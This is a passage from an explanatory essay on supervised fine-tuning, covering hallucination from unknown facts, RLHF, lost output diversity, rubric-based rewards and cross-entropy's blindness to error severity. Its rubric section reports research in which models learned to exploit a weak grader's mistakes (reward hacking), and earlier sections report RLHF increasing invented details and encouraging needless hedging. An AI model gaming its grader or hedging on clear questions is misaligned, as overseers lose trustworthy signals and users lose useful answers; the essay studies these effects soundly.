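This is good evidence that interference between similar names causes most of the forgetting. But it doesn't refute Schulman, whose argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model could also learn to guess about strange identifiers without becoming any less careful about cities.

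The evidence favours Schulman on questions the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions in the way its training data responded to unfamiliar examples. If those examples were given confident answers, the model will answer unfamiliar questions confidently. SFT on new facts therefore seems both to corrupt some facts the model already knew and to encourage it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

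### Answers copied from stronger models

A developer who can't afford to have experts write demonstrations can generate them with a stronger model for a cent or two each. But like an expert, the stronger model knows things that the smaller one doesn't, so training on its answers can do the same harm. Alpaca, for example, is a dataset of 52,000 answers generated with an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that models trained on this kind of data would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

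In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate training answers make a more accurate model. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from its own knowledge and once with retrieved documents. In a separate evaluation, 55.4% of the model's statements were correct with documents, compared with 39.1% without. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and had both copies write about 183 other people without documents. The copy trained on the biographies written with documents was less accurate, with 35.7% of its statements correct, compared with 37.9% for the other copy.

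Both copies of the model made about 13.5 correct statements per biography. The copy trained with documents also made 23.7 false ones, two more than the other copy. It seems to have learned how much detail a well-informed biography contains and guessed to fill it in. The difference is small and comes from one model, but one would expect better data to reduce false statements.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that open models trained on the output of systems such as ChatGPT improved in style, persona and adherence to instructions, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses, which helps explain why early imitation models seemed so impressive. Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that if two groups have equally good pretrained models, one can copy the behaviour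 of the other's assistant without paying for demonstrations.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning on public instruction datasets adds nothing useful to a model's knowledge. The paper compares full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples higher for factuality and helpfulness than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000. The LoRA model also scored higher on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

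LoRA mainly changed the first few words of each sentence, and the rest followed what the pretrained model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer, often for the worse. Human experts examined 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models and traced 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. They traced 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model gave an answer that contained material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. This resembles the confusion between Bergadena and Milan.

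LoRA does not always protect old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tried several versions of it, and accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, close to the 78% for ordinary SFT. The length of training may explain why their results differ from those of Ghosh and colleagues, who stopped after three passes. Kaplan and colleagues trained long enough for ordinary SFT to learn nearly all the new facts.

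### Why reasoning traces work better

Copying from stronger models has since become standard practice for mathematics and programming. The demonstrations are long reasoning traces, in which the stronger model writes out each step before its final answer. SFT on such traces produced the competition mathematics results of s1 and Rufus-Air. Ghosh and colleagues had anticipated that their findings might not hold for datasets made to teach step-by-step reasoning.

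A reasoning trace can bring a hard answer within the model's reach. Suppose a small model has only a 5% chance of giving 391 as the immediate answer to 17 × 23. A trace can split the problem into three easy steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all three right 73% of the time. Training on the trace teaches a procedure that the model can reuse on other numbers, but no such procedure would produce a fact like the founding year of an obscure company.

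Three other conditions have changed since 2023:

- The models start from a better position than the early imitation models, which began from the first LLaMA.
- Developers can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and discard traces that end in a wrong one. Nobody checked most of the early chat data in this way.
- Benchmarks with definite answers have replaced general impressions, so a gain in style alone no longer looks like a gain in ability.

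The best trace for training depends on the model being trained. In the research that Yu and colleagues survey, some teams choose the teacher's solution to which the student model already assigns the highest probability. Others remove problems that are too hard for the student, or have it rewrite a correct solution in its own way. Longer traces generally help, but one group found that accuracy falls again when they become too long. The best length increased with the difficulty of the task and decreased with the ability of the model. Another group found that traces paraphrased by a language model could work better than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

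### Does reinforcement learning cure the problem?

Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty, admit an error or question a false premise, and RL to teach it when to do so. RL suits the second task because it scores the model's own answers. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores -1, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Schulman thought that models could estimate their chance of being right, at least for simple questions.

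The InstructGPT results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a web page published in January 2022, gives averages over three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

For InstructGPT, fine-tuning on demonstrations cut GPT-3's hallucination rate by four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled the reduced rate. Ouyang and colleagues give the rate after RLHF as 21% in the paper's text, which makes the increase even larger. Many people who describe InstructGPT mention only that it hallucinated less than GPT-3.

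The first row covers tasks such as summarisation, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The prompt gives the demonstrator and the model the same information, so the low rate after SFT doesn't contradict Schulman's argument about hidden knowledge. The second row comes from a test of common misconceptions, on which RLHF nearly doubled the score and SFT left it unchanged. RLHF therefore made the model more truthful about the world but less faithful to the prompt.

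RL probably increases invention because it reinforces whatever the score favours. Lin and colleagues report that standard reward models often give higher scores to longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims. They also tested two versions of direct preference optimisation on biographies. Training the model to prefer the more accurate of its own attempts raised the share of correct statements to 41.6%, while training it to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents over its own lowered the share to 23.5%, with about 35 false statements in each biography. The second method is a stronger form of the mistake in SFT, because it pushes the model towards details it doesn't know and away from what it would have written itself.

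RLHF can also teach a model to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The model sometimes replied to a simple question that there was no single answer, even when there clearly was one, and the team suspects that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. Schulman also noted that a reward model trained on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another, so it can't easily determine how heavily to penalise a wrong guess relative to declining to answer.

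### Fitting the answers to the model

The most direct remedy is to test what the model knows before writing the demonstration. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The model trained on this data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original answers answered all of them and got 43.0% right. After 50 passes through the training data, the first model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, but the second had dropped to 38.8%.

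Accuracy on the answered questions hides part of the cost. As shares of all test questions, the results at the best stopping point are:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

In a hundred questions, the new model gives about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones. The 7 lost correct answers are a small case of Schulman's reverse error, since the model now withholds some facts it could have given. This tradeoff is well worth it for medical advice, but not for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

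A developer can also delete the unknown examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by aligning the fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. A filter that keeps only the surest facts would remove the maybe-known ones, which gave the best results in the first table. Testing what the model knows also takes a lot of work. Gekhman's team needed more than 15 million model answers to sort its short questions, and a long answer contains many facts that each need a test.

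Lin and colleagues avoid these tests by having the model write the factual demonstrations itself. Their method first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. For factual prompts, such as one about the history of coffee, it trains on answers that the pretrained model produces after seeing a few human examples. For other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon, it keeps the human answer. A second stage then rewards accuracy. The two stages together raised the share of correct statements in biographies by 5.6 points over standard training of Llama-2 70B, with part of the gain coming from the second stage, and the model followed instructions as well as before.

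Shorter demonstrations also help. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 cut the 1,000 LIMA answers down to their essentials. A model trained on the short versions was more factual and more helpful than one trained on the originals, though its answers had less depth. The short versions did less to train the model to keep writing beyond its knowledge.

None of this helps a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation for this. They first train the model on known facts for one pass and save a frozen copy. They then continue training with the new facts, adding a term to the loss that penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from the copy's. In the smallest model, this cut the forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts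 can train only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. In a test of this, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it still answered 93% of the old questions correctly.

The team also tried both methods on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca instruction examples. Standard SFT lowered the small model's accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a far smaller drop than in the experiments designed to provoke forgetting. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 85.2% and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. A judge model chose the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often than the standard SFT model's, but chose the attention-only model's answers less often.

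## Tasks with no single right answer

The Stanford lecture's example of an open-ended task is writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. Many different stories would be good, but a fine-tuning dataset usually contains only one of them, and the loss penalizes the model for giving probability to any other.

Suppose there are exactly 100 good stories, and the person writing the demonstration picks one uniformly at random. A perfect model gives each story a probability of 1%, so its loss is ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A model that answers a factual question correctly only 10% of the time has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The perfect model's loss is twice as high because the story data has an entropy of 4.6 nats.

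The loss can mislead even when comparing two models on the same task. A model that writes nonsense half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the 100 good stories has an expected loss of ln 200, or 5.3 nats, only 0.7 more than the perfect model. A model that always writes the same good story would please anyone who asks once, but its expected loss is infinite because it gives the other 99 stories zero probability.

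### Scoring by overlap

Researchers often compare a model's answer with the reference answer instead of using the loss, but this has the same problem. ROUGE, long the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with the reference. If the reference is "The council closed the bridge for repairs", ROUGE counts matches such as "council" or "closed the bridge".

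- "The council closed the school for repairs" contains six of the seven reference words, or 86%, but names the wrong place.
- "Traffic cannot cross while workers fix the bridge" contains two of them, or 29%, and is accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how often ROUGE scores favoured the same summary of a Reddit post as human labellers did. The scores matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only on demonstrations, but about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on better summaries from models trained with human feedback. On these better summaries, the probability a fine-tuned model assigned to a summary, which cross-entropy training raises, did no better than ROUGE. A reward model trained on human choices still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

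### Summaries that beat their references

These figures come from the experiment that did the most to establish human feedback as an alternative to copying human-written examples. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon's team selected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to reproduce the summaries. Labellers then made 64,832 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two summaries of the same post.

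The reward model r reads a post x and a summary y and returns a single number. Its loss on one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If the two summaries score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a probability of σ(1), or 73%, that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring one. The formula doesn't require any one summary to be correct, so two very different summaries of the same post can both score highly.

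The team then used RL to train the language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the fine-tuned model it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model has learned to judge. It also discourages the model from settling on a single way of writing.

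Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times larger won only 43% of its comparisons. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of the users' summaries would win 50%, so the feedback model did better than perfect imitation would have. In a separate rating from 1 to 7, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries scored 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users' own summaries.

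Some of this advantage came from length, because the feedback models learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against the references by about five points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

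The feedback models also did well on news articles, which were not in their fine-tuning data. The larger one nearly matched a model of the same size fine-tuned on reference summaries of news, though its summaries had about half as many tokens.

A reward model only approximates what people want. When the team trained its summarisation model heavily to score well on an early version of the reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, labellers tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

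The main weakness of the experiment is its choice of demonstrations. Reddit users write their summaries casually, and many of the summaries are poor. The team could not afford to collect an equally large set of carefully written demonstrations, so the results show that training on human feedback works better than training on Reddit users' summaries, but not that it works better than training on summaries by good writers.

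### When judging is easier than writing

OpenAI researchers made the missing comparison a year later. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had the same trained labellers write summaries of book passages and choose between pairs of summaries written by a model. A comparison took a third as long as a demonstration. Counting the time for one demonstration as one unit, their results for a 6-billion-parameter model were:

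| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Labelling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | about equal to the next row |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,700 | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13,300 | clearly better than the row above |

With the smaller datasets, an extra comparison improved the model about as much as an extra demonstration and was cheaper to collect. With the larger ones, further demonstrations added little, and the same number of comparisons helped more. This is good evidence that Stiennon's result did not depend entirely on poor references, though it comes from one task and one model size.

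Most readers can tell which of two stories is funnier without being able to write either, but judging is only easy if the judge can see what is wrong. A labeller has to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, and Wu and colleagues estimated that data collected this way would cost more than 50 times as much per example. They instead had the model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. At each step, labellers judged a summary only against the text it was made from.

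This saved a great deal of reading but lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning a dance. The model, which had only that passage, described a marriage proposal. A labeller with the same passage could easily miss the mistake. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received 6 out of 7 for slightly more than 5% of its book summaries, but on average its summaries were much worse than those people wrote.

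A judge can also lack the necessary knowledge, as crowd workers showed when they missed factual errors in the early ChatGPT imitations.

### Why fine-tuned models repeat themselves

Training on one answer per prompt also makes a model's answers more alike. Take the perfect storyteller, which gives each of the 100 stories a probability of 1%, and treat each story as a single token. One update on story A raises its score in proportion to 0.99 and lowers every other story's score in proportion to 0.01. If the dataset contained all 100 stories for this prompt, these changes would cancel over a full pass, since A would go up by 0.99 once and down by 0.01 ninety-nine times. If the dataset contains only A, nothing raises the other stories' scores again, and the loss keeps falling until the model always writes A.

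Pretraining has this problem to a lesser degree because its huge body of text contains many different continuations of similar openings. SFT datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them for several epochs.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the sentence "I like coffee", in which "tea" would also fit. Training with cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of "tea" and other alternatives even after "coffee" has become the model's first choice.

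Their method, GEM, changes the size of the pushes. Where cross-entropy lowers the score of a wrong token j in proportion to its probability pⱼ, GEM lowers it in proportion to

qⱼ = pⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/β),

and the reference token rises by the sum of these amounts. With β = 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A smaller β concentrates the pushes on the tokens that the model thinks most likely. Suppose the model gives "coffee" 90%, "tea" 5% and "jazz" 5%. Cross-entropy pushes "coffee" up by 0.100 and "tea" down by 0.050. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, GEM pushes them by only 0.031 and 0.016. Training therefore slows down much sooner once the reference token is ahead.

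The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers, with cross-entropy and with GEM. The GEM model's output was more varied, with an entropy of 0.76 compared with 0.42 for the cross-entropy model. When the models wrote a single answer, they performed almost equally well on programming problems, scoring 32.7% and 32.6%. The extra variety helped when they could make many attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, the cross-entropy model solved 75.5% at least once and the GEM model solved 82.5%. GEM needed about half as many attempts to match the cross-entropy model. It also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, with an average loss of 0.3 points on six general tests, compared with 1.5 points for cross-entropy.

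GEM favors varied answers, but this can also make poor answers more common. Its ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's frequency in the data raised to the power β, which makes rare answers more common whether they are good or bad. If 10% of the demonstrations are poor, the ideal GEM model with β = 0.7 gives a poor answer about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for cross-entropy.

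### How much variety is lost?

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect more widely. They fine-tuned six general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca and measured how much wording a model's answers to the same prompt had in common. They used Self-BLEU, an overlap score from 0 to 100 on which lower means more varied. A judge model rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 5. These are the results for Mistral-12B, which had been through pretraining only:

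| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short instructions: overlap | Short instructions: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

The paper that introduces TOFU attributes the loss of variety to two causes: the model forgets what it learned in pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. GEM mainly counters the forgetting. TOFU combines GEM with extra weight on reference tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

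Cross-entropy training increased the overlap in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, where overlap fell from 24.9 to 22.3. That model had already been trained as a reasoning assistant and kept reasoning step by step when asked to continue a story.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since the pretrained models also wrote worse answers. Another method in the study cut Mistral's overlap on stories to 3.7, but quality fell to 2.5. GEM and TOFU are more useful because they recover most of the variety and score only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on quality than cross-entropy.

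In mathematics, more variety could make a single answer less reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TOFU solved 88.0% of problems in at least one of several attempts, compared with 81.7% after cross-entropy training. But only 46.8% of the TOFU model's attempts were correct, compared with 60.1% after cross-entropy training. TOFU is therefore the better choice here if someone can check several answers, but cross-entropy is better for a student who asks only once. GEM got 61.5% of attempts right but solved only 76.2% of problems at least once, so its success with many attempts at programming doesn't extend to every task.

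Klypa and Cherednichenko also proved that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy with a temperature, a number that divides all the model's scores before the softmax. In theory, a developer could get the same ideal model by training normally and raising the temperature afterwards. But SFT stops well before reaching that ideal, so in practice the two methods give different models.

### Do different models give the same answers?

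A user who finds one assistant repetitive can try another, but this helps only if the other writes differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted the answers into vectors and measured how similar each pair was, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

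When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In the pooled answers of 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

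Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong baseline for judging how similar models' answers are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original study's models, they measured the similarity of pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore unusually similar, but much less so than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

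Models' answers to some requests are still strikingly similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither study has a sample of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer's team tried to collect a small sample from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

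Changing the prompt can also increase variety somewhat. When researchers asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so prompting seems to spread the answers more evenly over ideas the models already produced.

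These studies don't show how much of the sameness comes from SFT. RL or similar pretraining data could also cause it. Another plausible cause is training on demonstrations from the same few stronger models, because several developers would then be training their models on the same narrow set of answers.

### From one right answer to one right ranking

Preference data removes the assumption that one answer is correct, but a reward model still ranks all answers in a single order. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each item in a large set of answers and pairs of answers, compared with about three per item in most preference datasets. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer or considered answers about equally good. Training a model to maximize these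 models' scores can push it towards one of several equally good answers, which again reduces variety.

Developers increasingly grade open-ended answers with a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria that turns a complex judgment of quality into standards a grader can apply. In reinforcement learning, a judge model checks each criterion and the weighted total becomes the score, so any answer that meets the criteria can do well, however it is worded.

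*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a condition in which the blood is far too acidic. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

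The table scores two invented answers on a shortened version of their rubric, with the weights they used in training. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger but shows no calculation. The full-dose answer calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data, calls the acidosis severe and recommends giving the whole amount.

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
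| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Warns against correcting too quickly | 0.9 | yes | no |
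| Score (points earned / 5.3) | | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The rubric ranks the two answers correctly, but the dangerous one still earns a third of the points.

### What rubric training achieves

Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, which used about 3,500 of the HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, the scores were:

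| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge gives a mark after seeing the reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubrics made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, model-written rubrics made from reference answers | 35.9% |
| RL, rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

The expert answers were far more useful as a source of rubric criteria than as text to copy. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave a clearly lower score, so reference answers are still needed. Applying general criteria such as "the response is concise" to every prompt also worked less well than writing criteria for each prompt.

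The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights. In the main experiments, this method beat a plain mark from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on the GPQA science test. HealthBench somewhat favours rubric training, because it also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA is multiple choice, so its smaller gain is more independent evidence.

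### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

Later work gives reason to doubt that judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked its decisions against a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the models increasingly learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

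GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. It also credited claims that an answer only implied, or that merely concerned the right topic. In the bicarbonate example, a grader that accepts partly met criteria might credit the full-dose answer for showing the steps and for calling the acidosis severe, although both criteria also require caution. The answer's score would rise from 0.32 to 0.51, above the cautious answer's 0.49, and training would favour the dangerous advice.

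A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, and its error rate did not grow during training. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

But a better grader can't check for what the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the model from before RL. The trained model covered more of the requested points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because most criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a longer answer with more claims meets more of them. The evidence for this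 explanation is only correlational. Reward models favour length in a similar way.

Several groups have proposed repairs:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the way easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Its method groups criteria that must all hold. A rubric could then give no credit for the right formula when the dose is wrong.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn to satisfy one fixed list.
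- *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a way to find and repair faulty criteria before RL begins.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

These methods help most when people agree on what a good answer is but the rubric states it badly. In medicine and science, the judges on Mahmoud's panel matched human graders about as well as human graders usually match each other. Stories are harder to grade because readers disagree about qualities such as humor. A grader can easily check that a story contains a dog and a grasshopper, but to grade whether it is funny, the developer has to decide whose opinions count and how much.

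## Why cross-entropy does not weigh how serious an error is

Cross-entropy does not weight errors by how serious they are, whereas a rubric can give the dose in a medical answer more weight than the wording around it. Stiennon and colleagues' first criticism of cross-entropy was that it counts inventing a fact no more than choosing a different synonym.

### A tenfold overdose and a harmless synonym

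Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the reference answer is "5 mg". The model gives the token "5" a probability of 0.6, so the loss at this position is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The loss does not depend on whether the other 0.4 goes to "five", which means the same thing, or to "50", the adult dose and ten times too much for a child.

Later, the reference answer uses the word "begin" where the model gave a high probability to "start". If the model gave "begin" a probability of 0.05, the loss on that word is 3.0, about six times the loss at the dose, even though either word would be acceptable.

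The derivatives follow the same pattern. As before, a negative derivative means that training raises the token's score.

| Reference token | Alternative | Loss | Derivative for the reference | Derivative for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" (0.60) | "five" (0.40) | 0.51 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| "5" (0.60) | "50" (0.40) | 0.51 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| "begin" (0.05) | "start" (0.95) | 3.00 | −0.95 | +0.95 |

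So training pushes "50" down no harder than "five", and less than half as hard as "start". The push is even weaker when the dangerous token is unlikely. If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.39 and "50" a probability of 0.01, the derivative for "50" is only 0.01, and nearly all of the correction goes to the harmless spelling. But if the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it will still give an overdose in about 100 of 10,000 such questions.

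Cross-entropy loss measures how unlikely the reference token was under the model. This sometimes correlates with how bad the model's answer would have been, but only because a model that assigns a very low probability to the right token, such as a drug dose, will often generate a wrong one.

### Learning the odds first and weighing the costs later

A good defence of leaving severity out of training is that cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution, training would therefore reach the true probabilities regardless of how serious the possible errors were. Whoever uses the model could then consider how serious each possible error is when choosing an answer.

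Suppose a question about the same medicine doesn't mention the patient's age. In 90% of cases the patient is an adult who needs 50 mg, in the other 10% the patient is a child who needs 5 mg, and the model has learned exactly these probabilities. Suppose also that the adult dose does a child 100 units of harm and the child's dose does an adult 1 unit. Asking for the age takes time, which counts as 0.1 units of harm for either patient.

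| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| "50 mg" | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| "5 mg" | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Ask for the age | 0.1 |

The table shows that the most probable answer is the worst of the three, and finding this did not require training on severity. A student who loses one mark for any wrong exam answer can use the same probabilities and will correctly guess "50 mg". If the loss had penalized probability on "50", the model would give "50" less than its true 90%, and the student would have less accurate probabilities to work with. The same error can be more serious for one user than for another, which is an argument for keeping severity out of the model.

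The defence requires a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) assume such a model in one of their proofs, but note that the pretrained models they tested are far from that loss before fine-tuning.

A model that cannot match its training data perfectly has to accept some errors to reduce others, and the loss determines which ones. Suppose the questions now do mention the patient's age, but the model has room to learn only one more rule. It could learn to use the age or to match the user's British or American spelling.

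- Using the age saves 0.325 nats on each question about the dose, which is the entropy of a 90/10 split. If one answer in 1,000 involves such a question, this saves 0.0003 nats per answer.
- Matching the spelling saves 0.693 nats, the entropy of an even split, each time a word has two spellings. If this happens once in ten answers, it saves 0.069 nats per answer.

The spelling rule reduces the loss about 200 times as much, so the model with the lowest loss learns that rule. Considering how harmful each error is afterwards cannot fix this, because the model gives the same 90/10 odds for every patient. A cautious user would either give adults too little or have to ask for an age that is already in the question.

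A model with billions of weights has the capacity to learn both rules, but it trains for a limited number of steps. Each step follows the average gradient over many examples, so the model will usually learn a rule that reduces the loss a lot before one that reduces it only a little.

Noisy data causes a different problem, which even a model that fits the data perfectly would have. Suppose 3% of the people who write demonstrations about children's doses copy the adult dose of 50 mg by mistake. The model with the lowest loss then gives "50" a probability of 3%, although the chance that a child needs 50 mg is zero. Anyone who uses the model's probabilities to weigh the harm of possible errors will mistake the rate of writers' errors for the chance that 50 mg is correct. If most writers make the same mistake, the model will give the wrong dose a higher probability than the right one.

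Slips also have a large effect on a model that has already learned the right answer. Suppose the model gives the correct dose, "5", a probability of 0.999 and "50" the remaining 0.001. On another correct example, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score has a magnitude of only 0.001. On an example with the wrong dose, the loss is 6.9 and the derivative has a magnitude of 0.999, so the example affects the scores as much as 999 correct ones. A web-scale dataset may contain that many correct examples, but a fine-tuning dataset may contain the question only once.

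Even correct probabilities don't measure how serious an error would be, and chatbots normally sample tokens directly from the model's probabilities. Information about seriousness has to be added separately. RL can add it through reward models and rubrics, and SFT can add it through losses that weight tokens.

### What the average leaves out

Developers rarely look at the loss on one token. They look at the average over a whole validation set, in which the token for the dose is one of many. Take two models and a reference answer of 200 tokens:

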